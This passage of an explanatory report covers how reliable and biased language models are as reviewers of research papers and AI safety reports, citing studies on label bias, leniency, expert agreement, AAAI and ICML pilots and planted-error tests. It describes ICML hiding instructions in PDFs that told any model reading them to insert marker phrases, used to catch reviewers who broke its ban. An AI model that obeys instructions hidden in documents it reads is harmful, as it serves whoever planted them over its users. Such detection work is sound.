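# Language models as reviewers of research and safety reports: biases and reliability

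## What does a language model do when it reviews a document, and how is bias in it measured?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. When asked to review a research paper, a model will produce a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors and, on request, a mark out of ten, usually within minutes. Researchers and conferences already use models this way, and since 2026 at least one AI developer has had a model review its own safety reports. Most measurements of how reliable these reviews are have so far concerned research papers.

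Much of the appeal of using language models as reviewers comes from the volume of new research. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.53 million new studies in the Web of Science index for 2024, up 48% from 2015. Referees work unpaid, and editors struggle to find enough of them. In response, AAAI, a large AI conference, added one model-written review to the two human reviews in the first round for its 2026 meeting.

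### What goes in and what comes out

A *model reviewer* is a language model asked to assess a document. It receives one long text, usually with the instructions first (the role to play, the criteria to apply and the scale to use) and the document after them. This format does not separate the parts that should count from the parts that should not, so a filename, an author's name or someone else's earlier score can affect the assessment. The model then produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so the same request can result in a score of 5.8 on one call and 6.2 on the next.

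A review's *verdict* is the score, ranking or recommendation it ends with, and the kind of verdict depends on the task. In the simplest task, the model scores one document. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked for a writing-quality score from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, with no explanation. In a second task, the model compares two documents. The system in *APRES* (2026) showed a model up to 20,000 random pairs of papers with their reviews and asked which paper in each pair was better overall. It then used a rating method like the one used in chess to turn the wins and losses into a ranking, and counted the top quarter as accepted. In a third, much narrower task, the model judges whether a single claim goes further than the evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this task in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. It matters for safety reports, where much depends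 on how strongly a claim is worded.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A model can correctly judge paper A better than paper B when both are bad, and it can check every claim correctly and still miss that the experiment answered the wrong question. Researchers have not always kept the tasks separate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular set of human ratings of text summaries, in which raters judged five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies tested models against those ratings but asked the models for single scores or pairwise choices, used scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, and sometimes defined the quality being rated differently.

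### Papers and safety reports

Reviewers of a research paper check whether the methods are sound, whether the conclusions follow, and whether anyone has made a mistake or cheated. They also help select papers for a limited number of places in a journal or conference. A *safety report* is a document, usually a system card or risk report, in which an AI developer sets out tests of a model and its conclusions about risk. A reviewer of a safety report judges a single document on whether the evidence supports the conclusion about risk, and has no limited places to allocate. The author is a company with a commercial interest in what the reviewer concludes.

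The bigger difference is that a paper's readers can often inspect the data, the code or the proof, or at least repeat the experiment, while a safety report's readers often can't. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of model tests, describes how incomplete reports leave outsiders with too little evidence to challenge claims about risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological danger, notes that some reports give no human results to compare with the model's. Others include only tests run with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

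Some outside reviewers have seen material that the public reports leave out. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it worked from an unredacted copy. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on another Anthropic report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a 2025 pilot, METR also drew on interviews with key employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's own model reviewer could use internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model that reads only the published report can judge whether the argument is coherent, but it cannot check whether the report describes the evidence accurately.

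### Reliability, validity and bias

*Reliability* is how closely repeated reviews of the same document agree with one another. *Validity* is how closely a review tracks the quality or soundness it is meant to judge. *Bias* is a systematic shift in the verdict caused by something that should not affect it. These definitions come from measurement theory in the social sciences. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

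A reviewer that gives every paper a 6 is perfectly reliable but worthless. Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, and they test reviewers with two measures. *Invariance* is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and *sensitivity* is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. A good reviewer scores high on both. A reviewer that never changes its verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, while one that changes it after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so the average does not distinguish them.

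They then tested seven models on scientific claims, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the correct verdict. A relevant edit might remove the hedge from "may improve performance in this basin" or extend the claim to all basins, while an irrelevant one might change only the style. With invariance held to at least 90%, the models kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. This shows that stable verdicts are poor evidence that a model judges claims well. The test used single claims rather than whole papers, so the figures don't transfer directly to a full review.

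### How far human reviewers agree

Measuring validity requires knowing the right answer, and there is no answer key for the quality of a document. Researchers mostly use expert opinion instead, but experts disagree. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, cites an average agreement between journal reviewers of about 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also cites an experiment in which reviewers found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript.

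The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees and compared the decisions. They returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with five times as many papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

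| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on accept or reject | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 43 of 87 (49%) | 203 of 401 (51%) |
| Rejections that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

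About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The headline disagreement rate of 23% could be higher or lower depending on how papers are counted. It treats 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%. But many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16% if a paper that a committee marked as borderline is counted as agreeing with the neighbouring decision.

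Some of the smaller results are more worrying. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous, so agreement within one committee doesn't guarantee that another would agree with it. Sometimes one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. Reviewers also flagged papers for ethical concerns, which is perhaps the closest a conference comes to reviewing for safety. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

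More recent estimates are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025 and estimated 20–25% disagreement. This is exploratory work by a single independent researcher, and the simulation with four reviewers per paper overestimated consistency when checked against the 2021 experiment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

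To find where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part that all reviewers of the paper share, an offset for reviewers who are generally harsh or generous, and a remainder that reflects one reviewer's opinion of one paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. With the offset removed, about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores is opinion that the other reviewers don't share. On these figures, even a model that predicted the shared part perfectly would correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of 1.28/2.55) with a single human reviewer's scores. An imperfect correlation with one expert may therefore reflect the model's errors or the expert's.

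Cortes and Lawrence warn that "consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that accepted papers according to how many references they contained would agree with each other and both be wrong. When Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers, but they did find one among the rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but the pattern fits a review process that is better at spotting weak papers than at picking the best.

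These results are a reason to be careful with claims that models are "more consistent than humans". *APRES* makes such a claim by comparison with the 23% disagreement rate at NeurIPS, and it holds when the same model, or a closely related one, rates the papers a second time. But asking one model twice is like asking one referee twice, and NeurIPS asked different people. It is fairer to compare models from different developers. Many of those pairs were still more consistent than the human committees, but some agreed less than random decisions would have. Safety reports have no comparable human baseline, because few people review each one and no conference duplicates their work.

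### The matched-pair test

Bias is easier to measure than validity because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In a *matched-pair test*, a researcher makes two versions of a document that differ in only one feature, such as the author's name, and has the model review each version many times in separate conversations. If the average verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the feature caused the difference. Economists have long used the same design to study hiring, by sending out identical CVs under different names.

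Popov tested for bias by changing only a document's filename. He took four short texts of his own that had never been online, including a piece on junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer, and gave each one six filenames, such as Document.md, Document_from_Chen.md and Document_from_Claude.md. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on real ICLR submissions, varying the prestige of the authors' institution, how assertively the paper was written, the authors' reply to criticism, and the background material given to the model.

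Somebody has to decide beforehand that a feature should not count, and that decision depends on what the review is for. The second of those features, more assertive wording, is irrelevant to whether an experiment was well designed but highly relevant to whether the paper overstates its results.

A simple model of the score shows what the test can and can't pick up:

$$s = q + L + D + \varepsilon$$

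Here $s$ is the score on one call, and $q$ is the document's quality, or more exactly the average score this reviewer would give it under a neutral label. $L$ is the *label effect*, the average shift that a label causes across documents. $D$ is a further shift specific to this document with this label, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, which changes from call to call and averages to zero. Subtracting the neutral score from the labelled one removes $q$, so the test doesn't require knowing the document's true quality. But the test can't detect a reviewer that adds a full point to every weak paper, because it adds the point to both versions. Detecting that kind of leniency requires a comparison with experts' judgments.

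Averaging over repeated calls reduces only the noise, which is one of the four terms. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for a single call, it has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for the average of $n$ calls, which is 0.1 points after 25 calls. Suppose the document deserves a 5.0 and the label adds 0.3. The average will be close to 5.3 after 25 calls and even closer to 5.3 after 2,500, because more calls make the average more precise but don't remove the label's effect.

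$D$ can make individual scores wrong even when the average label effect is zero. This happens, for example, if a label adds half a point to one paper and takes half a point from another. Separating $D$ from $L$ requires testing more documents, not repeating calls on the same one. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 across documents, a test on four documents leaves an uncertainty of 0.1 in the average label effect, however many calls one makes. The distinction hardly matters for a single safety report, because its readers care about the sum of $L$ and $D$ for that document. Measuring that sum requires running the matched pair on the report itself, since an average over other papers doesn't include the report's own $D$.

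### How many calls, and how much harm?

Popov found typical label effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points on his ten-point scale, so it makes sense to ask how many calls it takes to see a shift of 0.1. The standard formula for the number of calls per version is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise and $\Delta$ the shift one wants to detect. The two $z$ values are 1.96, if one accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, if one wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$ this gives $2 \times 0.25 \times 7.85 / 0.01$, or about 390 calls per version. Someone who reviews each version once, or five times, and sees no difference has learned almost nothing about a bias of this size.

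The number of calls needed depends heavily on both the size of the shift and the noise. Doubling the shift to 0.2 cuts the number to a quarter. Noise of 0.5 is also fairly high for some current models. Popov measured a similar level (0.536) in a pilot with a small free model, but in his main run 95% of the marks from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lay within about 0.3 points of their average. That suggests a standard deviation near 0.15, in which case about 35 calls would be enough to detect a shift of 0.1. The cost is not prohibitive either. His 10,944 calls cost about $36, though the texts were short and a 200-page safety report would cost much more per call.

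How much a shift of 0.1 or 0.2 points matters depends on how many documents score close to the pass mark. Suppose 1,000 documents have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the pass mark is the mean, so 500 pass. If every score rises by 0.2 points, the documents that had fallen short by less than 0.2 now pass. They make up 7.9% of the distribution, so about 79 verdicts change. If the pass mark is set so that only the top quarter pass before the shift, about 68 verdicts change, and the number of passes rises from 250 to 318.

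The effect of a shift on verdicts depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores, not the length of the scale. Model reviewers tend to give scores that are close together, and all of Popov's lay between 2.5 and 6.8. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 1, the same 0.2-point shift would change about 155 verdicts.

The label changes 79 verdicts in a thousand, fewer than the roughly 230 on which two human committees disagree, but all 79 changes go the same way. Insofar as human disagreement is random, an author who loses one decision because of it may benefit the next time. A label effect falls on the same people every time, and if many journals or companies rely on the same model, those people can't get a second opinion elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argued that as long as reviewers on human committees make errors, some variation between them may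 be good, because it keeps one kind of paper from losing out everywhere.

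## How closely do its reviews match those of experts?

To measure the validity of a model's review, researchers compare it with an expert's. Some ask judges which of two written reviews is better, while others compare the scores that models and experts give to the same paper. Judges now often prefer the model's written review, but in the studies so far, models' scores have agreed poorly with experts' scores. All of these comparisons used research papers, not safety reports.

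### The Harvard comparison

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of models. King and Worthington work at a Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, which pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Its reviewers read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The model's reviews were therefore compared with much better ones than a journal usually gets from unpaid referees. King and Worthington also had little reason to want the model to outperform their own reviewers. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

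They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, but had no tools. In the other, it received a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then judged each pair of reviews blind. Three former editors of major journals also ranked ten randomly chosen pairs.

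Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors preferred the model's review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), and GPT-5.5 preferred it in every pair. The model's reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas the judges rated, including methods, theory and the use of sources. They made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

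Luck doesn't explain a 100% win rate over 134 pairs, but GPT-5.5 may have been judging something other than the quality of the reviews. Models can prefer text written by other models, even when the judge and the writer come from different companies. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the model's style, and Turner reports that the model's reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it among pairs of similar length. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 was only rewarding style or length.

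Rewriting a review changes its style but not its content, so the comparison may still have favoured one kind of content. A judge that works through a list of areas will tend to prefer a review that comments on each one. A good human referee might instead spend two pages on a single fatal flaw, and that review would do badly against the list. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports a related criticism from other researchers, that a language model wrote the list and nobody compared it with one written by people. They also point out that most of the papers were quantitative, and they suspect that the editors were judging outside their own fields. Erz nevertheless credits the study with careful ethics, protection of confidential manuscripts and many robustness checks, and he uses models to review his own drafts.

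The editors' judgements best address the worry about a model judging a model, but there are only 30 of them, and they aren't fully independent because the three editors ranked the same ten pairs. Treating them as independent gives a range of about 70% to 95% for the true rate of preference for the model's reviews. In the worst case, where three judgements on a pair carry no more information than one, the range widens to roughly 56% to 97%. Nobody told the editors that one review in each pair came from a model, but an editor in 2026 could easily have guessed, and that could have shifted the ranking in either direction.

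Even a clearly preferred review may be wrong. GPT-5.5 based its overall ranking on the reviews alone, and a judge without the paper can tell whether a criticism is specific and well argued, but not whether it is true. The separate check of claims against the manuscripts catches false statements about a paper, but not serious flaws that both reviews miss. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

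The study didn't test verdicts either. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal, and the model received the same instruction in the first condition. The result is good evidence that a current model can give an author useful comments, but almost no evidence about whether a model can tell a paper that should pass from one that should fail, which is closer to what a reader wants from a review of a safety report.

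### Smaller comparisons of written reviews

King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, with opposite results. In a study of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews were which rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

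The results may differ because the BMJ Open study looked at the substance of the points, while the cardiology editors rated each review as a whole. Preliminary results from Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, fit this explanation. An experienced editor rated 25 model reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions to The BMJ on a standard five-point questionnaire. The models averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the humans, and 3.72 for comments on writing, tables and figures, compared with 1.80. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were already old, so the favourable ratings don't depend on having the newest model. But five submissions and one editor are a very small sample, and the full study is meant to cover 200 submissions.

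A more demanding method is to judge each point in a review separately. The developers of a reviewing tool from CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) had expert scientists do this for 78 papers. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of them. That is a strong result because the comparison is with each paper's best human reviewer, not a typical one, but the model still fell short on more than half the papers. This figure and the earlier, higher figure come from different papers, models and judges, but this one comes from experts who assessed each criticism on its merits.

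### Leniency and the narrow range of scores

Models have done worst at scoring. *Leniency* is a tendency to score work higher than expert reviewers do, especially weak work. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) found an extreme case of it in *Pre-review to Peer review*. They built a dataset of about 28,000 papers with human ratings from OpenReview, a site where many machine-learning conferences publish their reviews. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) read the full papers and scored them out of ten. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98, while most human scores were between 3 and 7.

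On average, the models were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or below, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 points on papers rated 7 or above.

When a model's scores are all high, small errors on good papers are not evidence that it can judge them. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would also have small errors on good papers and large errors on bad ones. Its score would be exactly right on a paper that experts rated 8 and 6 points too high on one that they rated 2.

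Correlation is a better guide, because a reviewer can't do well on it by giving every paper the same high mark. Akella and colleagues gave five of the models only each paper's title, keywords and abstract, and the models' scores correlated with human scores at between roughly 0 and 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in human scores. By comparison, the scores of the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 correlated at 0.59. The committees read whole papers, but Akella and colleagues report that giving the models full texts did not bring a proportionate improvement.

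Two different faults can produce lenient scores, and a simple equation separates them:

$$m = a + b\,h + \varepsilon$$

Suppose $m = a + bh + \varepsilon$, where $h$ is the experts' average score for a paper, $m$ is the model's score and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The *offset* $a$ is the same for every paper, and the *slope* $b$ is how much the model's score rises when the experts' score rises by one point. If $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the model's scores are one point too high on average, and subtracting a point corrects them. If $b$ is close to 0, the model gives nearly every paper the same score. The model's score exceeds the experts' by $a + (b-1)h$ on average, so when $b$ is below 1, this gap is largest for the weakest papers. Stretching out the model's scores helps only if the small differences between them reflect quality, and with a correlation of 0.15 they mostly don't.

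If a model scores every paper one point higher than experts would, a conference that accepts the top quarter of its papers can ignore the offset, because the ranking stays the same. But when the model has to judge whether a single safety report meets a fixed standard, the same offset can make a report pass when it should fail.

Part of the leniency towards weak papers is a statistical artefact that even a perfectly fair reviewer would show. Some of the papers with the lowest human scores happened to get harsh reviewers, and a second human committee would score those papers higher too. Cortes and Lawrence's estimates of the variances in NeurIPS scores give a rough size for this effect. With three reviewers per paper, and after correcting for reviewers who are generally harsh or generous, about 75% of the variance in the average score comes from the part that reviewers share. A paper that scored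 2 points below the mean would then be expected to score about 1.5 points below it on a second review. This effect therefore explains about half a point of the models' leniency, which was at least 4.5 points.

Models differ in how leniently they score papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models from five developers review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. On ten-point scales, Llama-3.3-70B scored papers above the human average by 1.50 points at ICLR 2023, 1.81 at ICLR 2025 and 2.43 at NeurIPS. GPT-5.4 scored them 0.45 and 0.54 points below the human average at the two ICLR meetings, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was harsher than the human reviewers at all three conferences. A correction fitted to one model can therefore move another model's scores further from the human average.

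Li and colleagues conclude that models systematically overrate weaker submissions. The average gap can still be small if models are harsh on strong papers. Their sample probably also makes the gap look smaller than it would be in practice. They balanced the ICLR 2025 papers across rejections and three grades of acceptance, so about three quarters were accepted papers. A conference like ICML accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so its reviewers see far more of the weak papers that models overrate.

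Most of the 12 models also gave higher confidence ratings than the human reviewers did, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and these included even some models that gave harsh scores. Akella and colleagues found that models rated their confidence at 8 to 9 out of 10 however wrong the score was. A model's confidence rating is therefore little help in deciding which verdicts to check.

Models can also avoid the bottom of a scale. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reports a test in which open models had to say which quarter of the journal rankings a published paper came from. The best setup picked the right quarter 35% of the time and came within one quarter of it 78% of the time. The second figure is only slightly better than the 75% that a model would score by always answering "second quarter", which is within one quarter of the truth for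 three papers out of four. In the same trial, the best setup did not correctly place any paper from the bottom quarter. Journal rank is a crude measure of quality, but staying near the middle would be a problem with any target.

One finding in the models' favour comes from Akella and colleagues, who report that the models' scores matched later outcomes, such as citations, more closely than they matched human scores. Since human scores predict citations poorly among accepted papers, the models may be detecting something that referees miss. But many of these papers had been public for years when the models were trained, so the models' scores may also partly reflect the reputation the papers later gained.

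### What models comment on

Models and human reviewers differ in what they criticise. Li and colleagues sorted every criticism into categories and compared the shares. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, with GPT-5.4's share 15 percentage points lower. Several devoted a larger share to reproducibility, meaning whether the paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work, with GPT-5-mini's share 10 percentage points higher. Models were closer to humans in what they praised than in what they criticised.

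This may be because a model can read a badly organised paper without much trouble and can easily run through a list of missing details. If so, the lack of complaints about clarity is a blind spot, since people have to read the paper too. This would matter for safety reports, because readers can't challenge a conclusion they can't follow.

The models also wrote more than human reviewers, averaging between 194 and 516 words of strengths and weaknesses, compared with 155 for humans. Longer reviews are not always more insightful. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models were 4.5 times as likely as humans to repeat limitations that the authors had already admitted. A developer that lists the weaknesses of its own tests could therefore get a review that looks critical but mostly repeats that list.

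Li and colleagues found that the gap between model and human scores also varied by research topic. Models tended to score papers furthest above human reviewers when the topic was machine-learning systems, causal reasoning, or combinations of neural networks with symbolic logic. The gaps were smaller or less consistent for neuroscience, reinforcement learning, and AI safety and fairness. This is mildly reassuring for safety work, but it may not apply to developers' risk reports, which are very different from conference papers on AI safety.

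*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) looked for topic differences by having two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals, five times each, and checking which words were more common in the higher-scoring half. One of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured work on viruses, genes and cells over work on patients, students and surveys. The strongest signal was a stylistic one, the word "we", which appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring abstracts and 39.1% of the lower-scoring ones.

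Thelwall had no human scores for these articles, so he couldn't tell whether the virus papers were simply better. Instead, he compared the two models. Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. If two reviewers systematically disagree about a topic, at least one of them is biased. The comparison can't identify which one, and it can't detect a bias that both share. Shared biases are quite likely, since both models learned from human writing. In an earlier study of UK research assessment, Thelwall and his colleagues had found that human experts also gave higher scores to articles written in the first person and lower scores to qualitative research.

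### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest official use of model reviews so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in the full review phase one clearly labelled AI review. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

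Authors and committee members then rated individual reviews, both human and AI, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 5,834 responses, the AI reviews scored better than the human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). They scored worse on the other three, which were overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

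Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Biswas and colleagues conclude that committee members saw the AI reviews as a complement to human reviews, not a substitute. Among respondents, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly.

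These are opinions from people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews were AI-generated. They may also have liked the AI reviews better because those gave only advice, while human reviews included a score that could get the paper rejected. That would fit the finding that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, although authors may simply have more use for suggestions.

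The finding on technical errors seems to conflict with the Harvard study, in which the model made far fewer incorrect claims than the human reviewers. The AAAI reviews date from the autumn of 2025, so the newer model in the Harvard study may be more accurate. But many of the AAAI respondents were authors, who know their own papers better than outside judges do and may notice mistakes that a check against the manuscript would miss.

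We can't tell from the pilot how AI reviews affect decisions, because every paper got one and there was no comparison group. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The reviews may have mostly confirmed what members already thought, or members may not have paid them much attention.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, did have a comparison group, but its randomised experiment tested rules for human reviewers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). One policy banned language models entirely. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban.

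| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Decisions, scores and confidence barely differed whether or not reviewers could use a model. Reviews were about 7% longer when they could, and the senior committee members who oversaw the papers rated those reviews very slightly higher. Longer reviews tended to get better ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. A second experiment randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that allowed models or one that didn't, and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

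The experiment compared what human reviewers did under two policies, neither of which allowed a model to produce a verdict. As long as reviewers followed the rules, the results could have been the same whether the model scored papers very well or at random. They are therefore not evidence that a model's verdicts match a human's.

Many reviewers did not follow the conference's rules on using language models. In a survey of 1,486 participants after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it prohibited. The true rates could be higher or lower, since only a small share of reviewers responded and the organisers left out those they had already caught breaking the rules.

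Rule-breaking also dilutes the measured effect. If a policy affects scores only by changing how many reviewers use a model, the effect of use is roughly the effect of the policy divided by the difference in use. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. Dividing the upper end of the interval, 0.071, by 0.69 gives about 0.10 points, a small effect on a six-point scale. But Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews from the second experiment through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.071 by 0.128 gives 0.55 points, which is large when the papers' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The experiment therefore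 rules out a large effect of using a model for any purpose, but not a large effect of letting one write part of the review. Pangram makes mistakes, so 0.55 is only a rough limit.

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers also hid instructions in each PDF telling any language model that read it to include two phrases in its output, chosen from a list of about 170,000. They searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand. This caught 398 reviewers who had papers of their own at the conference, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers as a penalty. The method flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted to using a model. Reviewers could avoid detection by pasting in passages by hand, or by using the model without copying its wording. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post critical of the exercise, blames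 a reviewing system that pushes people to hand work over to models, and predicts that reviewers will check for watermarks before they upload a paper next year.

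## Does it find the errors that matter?

A model can write a review that resembles an expert's without checking anything, because many criticisms (too few comparisons, unclear writing, small datasets) fit almost any paper. Finding a specific mistake is much harder to fake. If a researcher has changed a number in a results table, or an author has withdrawn a proof because of a faulty lemma, the error is known and we can check whether the review mentions it. Human reviews can't serve as the answer key, because referees disagree with each other and often miss serious flaws. The tests so far have used research papers and experiment proposals, not safety reports.

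### Planted errors and admitted errors

In a planted-error test, researchers take a paper they believe to be sound and make a small change that introduces a mistake. They check that the mistake is real and that a careful reader could detect it. The model then reviews the altered paper. A judge, usually another model, compares the review with a description of the mistake and decides whether the review caught it.

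Planting errors lets researchers control how many there are and how serious they are, but it also means that researchers choose how hard the errors are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. He had to abandon his first set because the models caught its errors too easily. The best model caught 71 errors in the final set, but that result depends as much on the difficulty of the errors as on the model's ability. Nobody knows how closely his mix of errors matches the mistakes in real papers.

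The second design uses mistakes that authors have admitted. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test set called SPOT from withdrawn papers on the preprint site arXiv and comments on PubPeer, a site where readers point out problems in published work. They kept comments that identified a specific section, figure, equation or table, and dropped any error that a reader could detect only with outside material. They then limited the set to recent papers whose authors had acknowledged the error, and two groups of people checked what remained. This reduced more than 27,000 candidates to 83 papers with 91 errors, all serious enough for a correction or retraction.

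These errors are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed and the authors admitted. Retraction notices are also public, so a model's training data may describe the error, or the model may find the notice by searching the web.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a reviewer catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a reviewer catches 7 of them but wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. Its recall is 70% (7 of 10) and its false-alarm rate is 20% (18 of 90). It was right about 7 of the 25 papers it flagged, so its precision is 28%. Of the 75 papers it didn't flag, 3 contain a serious error, so a clean review lowers a paper's chance of having one from 10% to 4%.

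Precision depends on how common errors are, as well as on the reviewer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

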